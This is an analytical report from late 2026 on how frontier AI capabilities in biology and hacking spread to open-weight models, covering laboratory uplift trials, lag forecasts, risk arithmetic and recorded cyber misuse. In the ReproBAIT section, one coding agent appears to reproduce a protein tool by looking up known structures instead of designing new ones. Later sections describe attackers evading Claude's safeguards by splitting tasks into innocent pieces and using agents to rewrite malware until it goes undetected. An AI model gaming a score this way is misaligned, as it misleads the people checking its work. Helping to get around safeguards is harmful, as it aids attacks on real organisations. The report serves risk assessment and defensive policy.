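Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. These results suggest a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely, at least for the models of mid-2025.

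The trial's result was so uncertain because far fewer people succeeded than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, who on average predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

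### Why the results differ

Laboratory tasks, unlike written ones, require a physical result that meets a standard. Novices may also struggle to use good advice because they don't know which questions to ask or which answers to doubt. Even in the written trial, models alone often outperformed novices using them. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows a technique better than text does.

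Lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle, because the models also gave wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined a task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the practical work. According to laboratory notebooks, only 29 people in the AI group used the right materials with the right method in their last attempt. Hands-on skill had looked like the main obstacle because the original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in that group who requested materials as having asked for the right ones, yet only 12 finished the task.

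The new counts separate the two obstacles. About 48% of the 60 got the choices right, and 41% of those people then succeeded, which gives the overall success rate of 20%:

0.48 × 0.41 ≈ 0.20

With perfect advice, everyone would choose correctly and the overall rate would rise to 41%, about double. Any further gain would have to come from better practical work. The gain from advice might be smaller than this, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

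Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift, but so far they have tested only the models' advice, not what people can do with it.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology could benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but all their participants were close to beginners. A small group that includes one trained biologist could therefore get more from a model than any of these trials suggest.

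### Specialised biological models

Specialised biological models predict protein shapes, as AlphaFold does, or design new molecules. They need far less computation than general models because they learn from one kind of scientific data instead of a large share of everything people have written. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) notes that developers publish many of these tools openly, but some hold back methods or data to protect their business or to limit misuse.

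Withholding a tool's code may achieve little if a general model can recreate it. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a description of a published tool, its training data and 12 hours on a single graphics card, without internet access. They scored each attempt against the original tool on one measure of performance.

One of the three tools designs molecules, and its developer had never released the code. All four agents roughly matched its score, at an average cost of about $13 an attempt. On a well-known protein design tool, an agent using the open-weight Kimi K3 reached 97.7% of the original's score in its best attempt, and one using Claude Opus 5 exceeded it. Those attempts cost about $19 on average. No agent clearly reproduced the third and most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to, but its program looked up known protein structures instead of designing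 new ones.

Three limitations weaken these results somewhat. The agents aimed at a single score, and a copy can match that score without being as useful as the original. Some agents may also have memorised published code during training. Most importantly, the researchers supplied the data. NTI considers data a critical bottleneck for biological models and expects gaps in data to widen the divide between open and proprietary models.

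Data is therefore a natural place for a safeguard, and some developers leave hazardous material out of the training data for open-weight biological models. Wei (2025) considers it unclear how well this works against someone who trains the model further, and proposes a set of tests, BioRiskEval, to find out. Excluding data from general language models has made dangerous knowledge harder to restore, but that may not hold for biological models. If agents can train a whole biological tool in 12 hours on one card, a group that has the missing data would probably have enough compute to add it back. Exclusion is likely to work best where the data is hard to obtain.

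### Has the dangerous knowledge already spread?

On one reading of this evidence, the knowledge is already widely available and the remaining barriers are weak. Open-weight models beat experts on written tests and often answer dangerous questions. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience offers little protection. The laboratory trial offers some support for this, since 55% of the people without AI learned to keep human cells growing, far more than the researchers had expected.

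On the other reading, practical barriers are still the main obstacle. Only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks, even though they had eight weeks, a stocked laboratory and no need to hide. They also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. More accurate advice from newer models would not remove those barriers.

Automated laboratories could weaken the practical barrier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and helped when equipment failed. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, and they do not show that a novice could do dangerous work there.

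For now, the second reading fits complete beginners better, because the only large laboratory trial found at most a modest benefit. That reading is less certain for people with some training, whom the trial excluded, and for late-2026 models.

A new laboratory trial could decide between the two readings. One group would use current open-weight models with their refusals removed, and the other would use only the internet. Participants would include novices and people with basic training, and they would have to take a harmless project from planning and obtaining materials to a finished result. If the AI group succeeded several times as often and reached a substantial success rate, the first reading would be right. If the models gave correct advice and the two groups still did about equally well, practical barriers would be the better explanation.

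If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in 2025, such a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Detecting a tripling would take about 100 per group. Reflection AI has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

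## Forecasting when a new capability becomes widely available

The lags measured so far are for capabilities that have already spread. Forecasting the lag for a new capability requires an assumption about how lags will change, and the simplest is that their recent trend will continue.

### A forecast for 3 December 2026

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) applies this assumption to the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from Artificial Analysis. Open models had been catching up with closed ones on this index since the summer of 2024. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the gap and projected that it would reach zero around 3 December.

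Dborin then repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks. The average gap was just under five months and showed almost no trend over the whole period. In coding, open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most other benchmarks the gap had grown moderately. Dborin therefore doubted the December date, despite the title.

The gap did not close on 3 December. Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the best closed model, with a score of 337 against 368. This is only a loose test of Dborin's forecast, because Raschka used the Progress Index and Dborin used the Intelligence Index, whose tests change between versions. On the Intelligence Index, Mozilla found on 1 September that closed models still held the top four places. The flat average of five months was longer than the 93 days Raschka measured, but closer to it than zero was.

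A single release can move such a forecast by months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives the lag on the Intelligence Index for each open-weight model that beat all earlier ones. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and fell to 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. A line through those two points reaches zero in September 2026. In June, GLM-5.2 came out with a lag of 3.4 months, and a line from DeepSeek V3 to GLM-5.2 reaches zero in March 2027. Dborin's line used more points and was less sensitive to a single release than these two, but one release could still shift it.

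Extending the trend in a straight line also ignores why the lag changed. Much of the improvement came from coding, where open models trail by only a month or two and so cannot gain another year. A developer whose model reached the frontier would have less reason to publish the weights, so the gap might stop shrinking just before it closed. A forecast for a dangerous capability should start from the lag for that capability, and its range should be wide enough to cover the differences between test results.

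### What could shorten or lengthen the lag

Closed developers train their models with far more computation than open-weight developers do. Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two ECI points of it, with about one eleventh of the computation. Several leading open-weight models from May 2025 to January 2026 used between 4 and 6 × 10^24 operations, yet the best scores among them rose by six points. Better methods and data, probably including other models' answers, explain more of that rise than extra computation does.

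Interconnects was surprised that closed developers had not used their computing advantage to pull further ahead, and still expects them to do so. It also predicts funding trouble for Chinese open-weight developers. If that trouble began in December, the effects on their models would appear between March and September 2027.

Secrecy about methods lengthens the lag for as long as the secret lasts. When OpenAI published its models' prediction errors in November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Patel and Han's small experiments suggest that followers would gain more from knowing how the leaders prepare their training data, since better data saved over three times as much computation as better recipes. Cloutier and colleagues think that other laboratories eventually work out every such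 advance. According to Interconnects, a harder advantage to copy is closed developers' ability to train on feedback from the many people who use their agents at work.

Laboratories can also hold back their best models. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra for more safety testing and limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Holding a model back makes the published lag look shorter, because the lag is measured from a later date, but it also keeps followers from distilling the model. Frequent releases, by contrast, give followers more new models to learn from. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the current era of agents, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era.

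If distillation saves followers as much computing as Ho estimated, restricting it could add months to the lag. Interconnects, however, expects that rule changes will not decide the balance between open and closed models.

A decision to stop publishing weights matters most if several developers make it at once. In March 2026, Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service. The model scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than the open-weight Kimi K2.5, but 20 days later Moonshot published the stronger Kimi K2.6, so Alibaba's choice made little difference to what others could download. The lag would grow much more if Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all kept their next models closed. Recent decisions have favored open weights. Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory returned to them in the summer and that the US government considered a ban but decided against it.

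AI systems that do AI research could widen the capability gap between leading laboratories and small groups, even if the lag in months stays the same. A better model does more research, which helps produce a still better model, and the leading laboratory benefits first. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded from METR's November evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research much more than expected.

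Suppose research doubles in speed for any developer whose model reaches a certain level, and followers reach this level four months after the leader. During those four months the leader advances twice as fast as the followers, so the capability gap doubles. Once the followers speed up too, they cover the larger gap in the same four months, so the time lag doesn't change. If followers can rent the leader's model for their own research, they speed up sooner and the capability gap grows less.

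### The acceleration in pretraining

Leading laboratories' recent progress in pre-training may be harder to copy than their earlier advances. Researchers measure this progress with log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which is a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After processing the first three words, the model gives a probability that the next word is "chocolate". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to each token that actually comes next, averaged over the text, so a lower loss means better predictions.

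OpenAI published this figure for 13 base models (models before post-training), measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

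The lag between leaders and followers could lengthen if leaders now gain mainly from better pre-training, because followers would need more computing power or their own discoveries to keep up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. Followers can imitate those gains most easily through distillation, which means training on a model's answers. Distillation passes on the broad knowledge from pre-training less well.

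The acceleration may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous writer argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied the research and computing power accumulated over that time all at once. If so, followers need to close one large gap, as they have done before, rather than keep up with a leader who continues to move seven times as fast.

Part of the change could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's test set is small and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though that switch would not explain a break in 2026. Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer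 answers. The sevenfold figure therefore should not go directly into a forecast of the lag.

The lag had not visibly grown by November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the Progress Index. But the closed model it matched was released on 1 September, two days before GPT-6 Astra. The time open-weight models take to match the Astra models will be a better test of whether followers can keep up.

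### When an open-weight model might match GPT-6 Astra

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. Unlike the 32-step network that Mythos Preview completed in April, Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

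| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so the results show what the models can do without them. This is the relevant comparison for an open-weight model, because its users can remove its refusals. An error in the set-up also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

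OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates the release of GPT-6 Astra to 3 September 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra came out around 18 November. The date of an equal open-weight model is the release date plus the lag:

T_open = T_closed + L

| Lag | Equal to GPT-6 Astra | Equal to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 January 2027 | about 18 March 2027 |
| 7 months | 3 April 2027 | about 18 June 2027 |
| 10 months | 3 July 2027 | about 18 September 2027 |

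AISI and CAISI both measured a four-month lag for GLM-5.2's hacking skills. A lag of seven months is close to AISI's result on its older network and is the top of the range in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A lag of ten months is the top of the range both for private benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?* and for AISI's 2025 hacking tests.

The April date is the best single guess for when open models will match GPT-6 Astra, because open developers would only have to advance as fast as closed ones did to meet it. GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in late August, matched closed models from about February on Epoch AI's hacking index. To match GPT-6 Astra by 3 January, open developers would have to make seven months of closed-model progress in little more than four months. Newer models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro may already have made some of that progress, so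 January is possible but unlikely.

"Equal" here means that a model solves Zero Energy reliably. Eleven successes in 11 independent runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above 76%, so an equal open-weight model should succeed in most of its runs. An open-weight model that succeeds occasionally could come much sooner. Kimi K3 completed the older network once in ten runs, and its weights were due 111 days after Mythos Preview was announced. The date 111 days after GPT-6 Astra's release is 23 December 2026.

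The forecast depends on several assumptions, and different observations would show each one to be wrong.

| Assumption | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|
| Open developers stay between four and ten months behind | An open-weight model solves most runs before 3 January, or no developer anywhere has matched GPT-6 Astra with a model it is willing to publish by 3 July |
| A developer that matches GPT-6 Astra soon publishes the weights | A Chinese developer offers an equal model on its own service but keeps the weights for months |
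| The developer does not successfully remove the hacking ability | A published model equals GPT-6 Astra in general ability but fails on Zero Energy, even after outsiders train it further on hacking |
| The set-up error did not decide the result | GPT-6 Astra often fails when AISI repeats the test without the extra access |

AISI has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. Unless AISI also tests open-weight models, outsiders will have to judge the forecast from easier tests or real attacks, and could get the date wrong by months.

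### If the frontier slows down

Pachocki proposed that laboratories pace themselves with shared limits based partly on pretraining loss. A laboratory that reached a limit would pause until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If the leaders paused while followers continued, the next capability would spread after a shorter lag.

Suppose that open-weight models are seven months behind and every closed developer stops improving its models for three months. Followers still match the leaders' existing models on the same dates as before, because those models are already out. When the leaders start again, the followers are only four months behind. For a pause of P months that is shorter than the original lag L, the lag for later capabilities is

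L − P.

The pause delays the next closed model by three months but does not delay the open-weight model that matches it.

The published lag would not reveal this while the pause lasted. Every level that open developers reached in those three months would be one that closed models had first reached seven months earlier, so the lag would still be seven months. The gap in capability would shrink immediately. With the gap of 8 ECI points that Epoch AI measured in early 2026 and progress of 14 points a year, open developers would close it in about seven months if the leaders stopped completely. If the leaders slowed to half speed, closing it would take about 14 months:

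8 / (14 − 7) ≈ 1.14 years.

These figures assume that followers progress independently of the leaders. In practice, followers learn from closed models' answers and from seeing what is possible. They could keep doing this until they matched the leaders' existing models, but would then have to make their own discoveries, so the last part of the gap would probably take longer to close.

The leaders might also keep improving under a limit on pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Laboratories that reached the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning or spend the time finding better ways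 to train. Open-weight models would then catch up more slowly than the arithmetic suggests, because the leaders would still be improving.

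## From access to harm

If an open-weight model matches GPT-6 Astra in the spring of 2027, small groups will be able to download it, but the download will not harm anyone by itself. Someone still has to choose a victim, carry out the attack and, if the aim is money, get paid. Agents can do much of the work of carrying out the attack. The harm from wider access depends on how many people attempt attacks and whether they can do the work that agents don't.

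### What agents add to a small group

A hacking operation used to need people to search for weak systems, write tools, break in and sort through the stolen data. An AI agent can do much of this, so a group no longer has to recruit someone for each job. In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The activist also built a search engine covering tens of millions of stolen records, so that anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

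Agents also work in parallel. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Another criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days by adapting one successful method to each.

Finally, agents can keep working while their owners are away. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had a lead agent divide work among many other agents. The group saved target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions, and its search for software flaws continued unattended. One of its projects produced more than a dozen suspected flaws that were previously unknown in a month. However, the group is poor evidence of what beginners can do, because one of the students had been an intern at a security company and was applying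 for a job in offensive hacking.

A simple formula shows why headcount matters less. If agents do a share a of the work without taking up any human time, the same people can handle

1 / (1 − a)

times as many victims. That is ten times as many if agents do 90% of the work and 100 times as many if they do 99%. The remaining human work then sets the limit. In Anthropic's cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed what they had stolen and decided how to make money from it. A group might therefore increase its break-ins much faster than its income.

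Lower costs also change which victims are worth attacking. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of producing a $20,000 ransom, so it earns $1,000 on average. An attacker who spends $5,000 on skilled labour per attempt loses money, while one who spends $100 on an agent makes an average profit of $900. Anthropic expects lower costs to lead to more attacks on previously marginal targets, with less human effort in each.

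### What agents do not supply

AI agents do not give anyone a reason to attack. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged AI unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Cheap tools could still lead someone with only a vague wish to attack to try it, especially someone who would never have spent years learning to hack.

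Stealing data is also only one step in making money from it. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes a criminal economy with payment channels, markets for hacking tools, and brokers who sell access to networks. An extortionist has to persuade a victim to pay, then move the money without getting caught. Agents can help with parts of this. The criminal who attacked the AI companies also used software to open verified accounts in bulk on exchanges and marketplaces, which might make it easier to move money. But the person who collects the money still bears most of the risk of arrest.

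A biological or chemical attack also requires materials and laboratory work, and few of the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial completed even the core tasks.

Agents do not make an attack secret either. The NCSC found that current attack scaffolds are noisy and easy to detect. Some attackers using ARTEX, a popular scaffold, left its name in the label their software sent to the victim's server. People make mistakes too, as when one ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of a server and the passwords to several of the group's messaging bots.

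However, skilled attackers can use agents to hide better. A group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage had agents check whether security products detected its malware, then rewrite the malware until the products no longer detected it. Open-weight models also help attackers keep their work secret. Saxe argues that fear of leaving a record on a developer's servers had discouraged attackers from using agents, and that GLM-5.2 removed this problem for anyone who could run it privately.

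An attacker also has to know how to use the agent. In June, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that much of the AI-generated malware researchers had found was not very good (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*). Attackers wanted to use AI at scale, but most lacked the skill. ARTEX appeared the following month and supplied some of that skill as ready-made software.

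### The arithmetic of many groups

Wider access increases the number of groups that could attempt something catastrophic. Suppose N groups each have an independent chance p of causing a disaster. The formula for repeated attempts by one group then gives the chance of at least one disaster:

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A risk that looks negligible for each group can become large when enough groups try. If each group independently has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% for ten groups, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

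N has to be the number of groups that try to cause harm, rather than the number that could. Download counts are a poor guide to N because most people who download a model don't want to hurt anyone.

The groups' chances of success are also linked. Many use the same scaffolds and models, so they tend to find the same weaknesses, and one repair can stop all of them. Suppose the groups share a method that has a 1% chance of working. If it works, each group has a 10% chance of success, and otherwise none can succeed. The average p is still 0.001, but the chance of at least one disaster among 1,000 groups is now about 1%, compared with 63% if the groups were independent. The expected number of disasters is one in both cases, but with a shared method it comes from a 1% chance of about 100 disasters at once. Shared tools therefore make a disaster less likely but could make the worst outcome far worse.

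Groups also differ in their p. Zhang lists six ways in which attackers vary: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. Suppose ten of the 1,000 groups each have a 10% chance of success and the other 990 have none. The average is again 0.001, and the chance that at least one group succeeds is 65%, almost the same as before.

The difference matters when access spreads further. If another 1,000 groups join and all of them resemble the 990, the risk stays at 65%. Someone who assumed that every group had a p of 0.001 would wrongly expect it to rise to 86%. Groups that gain access later are probably less skilled and poorer than the first, so the average p may fall as N rises.

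The largest problem is that nobody knows p. Failed attempts seldom become public, and disasters are too rare to give a reliable rate. If 1,000 independent attempts had produced no disaster, p could still be as high as about 0.003 with 95% confidence. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one disaster. The same record would fit a p of 0.00001, which would make that chance about 1%. Better models and better defences also change p, so even a long record would soon be out of date. The formula shows how small risks add up, but it can't be used to estimate the danger without good values for N and p.

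### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a model, what it adds to existing tools, can be written as a difference:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it.

Claims based on access alone leave out how much harm the model adds. Criminals may be able to download a model and use it in an attack, but if they would have carried out the same attack with another tool, the model did not increase the harm.

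Figures for AI-related crime also don't isolate the harm that AI added. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.877 billion in losses reported to the centre. The added harm could be lower than $893 million, because some of the fraudsters would have succeeded without AI, or higher, because many victims never learn that a fraudster used it.

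Marginal risk can also mislead, depending on the baseline. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks a month without a capable open-weight model, 150 with one such model and 155 with two. Each developer can truthfully claim that withdrawing its model would prevent only five attacks a month, but together the models add 55. Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. A developer deciding whether to release one model needs a different baseline from a government deciding how to treat all open-weight models, and the government will usually find a larger risk.

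### The record of misuse

In 2025, Anthropic described two very different attackers who had used its agent, Claude Code. The first, described in August, was a lone extortionist who had stolen data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the second, a group that the company attributed to the Chinese state and whose spying operation it had detected in mid-September.

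Fortune (2025) reported that the state-linked group had tried to infiltrate about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into small tasks that seemed innocent. The group succeeded against government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

The extortionist had already used an agent against many victims before Anthropic detected the state-linked group, so small actors did not need a state to show them how. The extortionist and the group both used a closed model, and they differed more in their aims than in their tools. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the group's methods had since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

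In a wider sample, most attackers were still using AI mainly to prepare their attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. Their score adds together the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact, so it does not measure the chance that an attack succeeds. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

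ARTEX then made agent-run attacks easier to organise. Its developer published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and attackers were using it by August. According to an FBI alert of 13 November, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a user states a goal in ordinary language and the software directs agents to carry it out. Some attacks went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI linked ARTEX to the theft of personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The developer withdrew the software on 8 October, but other people's copies and a paid version remained available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

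On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to scaffolds "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency said ARTEX was attracting the most attention and named five other scaffolds.

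Attacks overall may have risen less than AI-assisted attacks, because some attackers may have switched from older methods to agents. Three weeks earlier, UK officials had said that companies were finding and fixing far more software flaws. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

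The FBI issued a broader warning on 5 December, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). US agencies now call AI "super intelligence". The FBI warned that since at least October, attackers had used AI against critical infrastructure organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. It based its description on its own investigations and reports from others. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI did not identify the attackers, announce any arrests or specify which US agencies they had targeted. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

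The table separates these cases by how the attackers got access to a model.

| Activity | Access to a model | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked spying, 2025 | Claude, a closed model | Anthropic observed it on its own service |
| French-speaking activist, spring 2026 | Claude, through stolen API keys | Anthropic observed it on its own service |
| ARTEX attacks since August | Mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash series | The FBI cites an analysis of attackers' ARTEX installations |
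| UK rise since September | Open models or resold access | The NCSC names both but does not divide the attacks between them |
| Attacks in the FBI's December warning | Not established | The FBI names ARTEX and mentions other scaffolds, but no models |
| US technology outages in mid-November | No established link to AI | Officials had not linked them to ARTEX or AI by 17 November |

*What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence connecting the outages to the FBI's ARTEX alert. They belong in the table because they began around the time of the alert, which made it tempting to connect the two.

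ARTEX provides the best evidence that attackers are using open-weight models, but it is unclear whether they downloaded the weights. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its Flash models and also sells access to the models. The FBI attributed the models' popularity to their abilities, their low price and their lack of visible safeguards when a user describes the work as security testing, all of which could also attract customers to a hosted service. If most attackers never downloaded the weights, keeping the weights private would not have stopped them, but DeepSeek could have monitored and banned them.

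### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

The NCSC found that the attackers exploited known kinds of weakness and their agents used tools a typical attacker could already get. It judged that ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own cases, which involved stolen passwords, unpatched equipment, exposed services and phishing. Their agreement is good evidence because the NCSC hears from victims, while Anthropic sees what attackers ask its models to do.

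"Not novel" describes the general methods better than it describes the flaws, some of which were previously unknown. The French-speaking activist used Claude to exploit an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress on at least four sites. The group with the undergraduates also found unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own test environment. Agents had therefore begun to give some attackers new ways into systems, though most attackers did not need them.

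AI agents can add a great deal of risk even when they use familiar methods. If agents double the number of attempts and make each one 50% more likely to succeed, the number of successful attacks triples. The NCSC warned that an agent could find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected service that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Organisations with good security can avoid most of these attacks, but for the many with poor security, how easy attacks become matters more than whether the method is new.

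The same finding is reassuring about disasters, at least for now. The known attacks were mostly thefts, extortion and spying against systems with avoidable weaknesses. They are evidence that wider access makes such crimes more common, but they are little help in estimating p in the formula for catastrophic attacks. A disaster would probably require breaking into better-guarded systems, or causing physical damage after getting in.

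That reassurance may not last, because it is based on attackers who mostly used cheap or older models. On 1 December, the day AISI published its results for the two Astra models, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all organisations. If small groups gain frontier-level capability, one of the first signs would be break-ins at well-maintained networks through unreported flaws.

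## What a delay achieves, and whom it delays

Frontier-level hacking ability has so far taken months to reach models that anyone can download, and defenders can use those months to prepare. In a defender-first window, a developer lets chosen defenders use a new model before the public can. These defenders find and fix flaws in their own systems, leaving fewer weaknesses for attackers who later obtain a comparable model. The UK AI Security Institute describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as this kind of preparation time.

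The argument holds only if defenders can finish their repairs in time and attackers have no quicker way to get an equivalent model. Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, provides evidence on both points.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

About 50 organisations took part at first, most of them companies and nonprofits whose software many others depend on. After a month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which were that severe. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

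The model may not account for all of the apparent gain in discovering flaws. According to jc-aiwiki, a website that keeps notes on AI research, Epoch AI found the real gain unclear because spending on the search had surged at the same time.

Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total. The data are better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November. Both sets of totals cover flaws of every severity.

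| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, between these dates, so maintainers had patched at most about 600 of the reported flaws when a model with similar exploit-building skill became available to everyone. The backlog was also growing. Maintainers patched about three flaws a day between May and November, and at that pace the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years to patch.

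In May, Anthropic had expected many more patches soon, because the software industry usually allows 90 days before publishing a flaw. That period ended by 20 August for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had been for these flaws, 61% of the flaws would still have had no known patch in November.

The situation may be somewhat better than these figures indicate. Anthropic can miss a patch that a maintainer releases without an announcement, and it sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. It also removed duplicates from the November totals, which makes the two dates slightly harder to compare (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). However, a patch protects only the users who install it.

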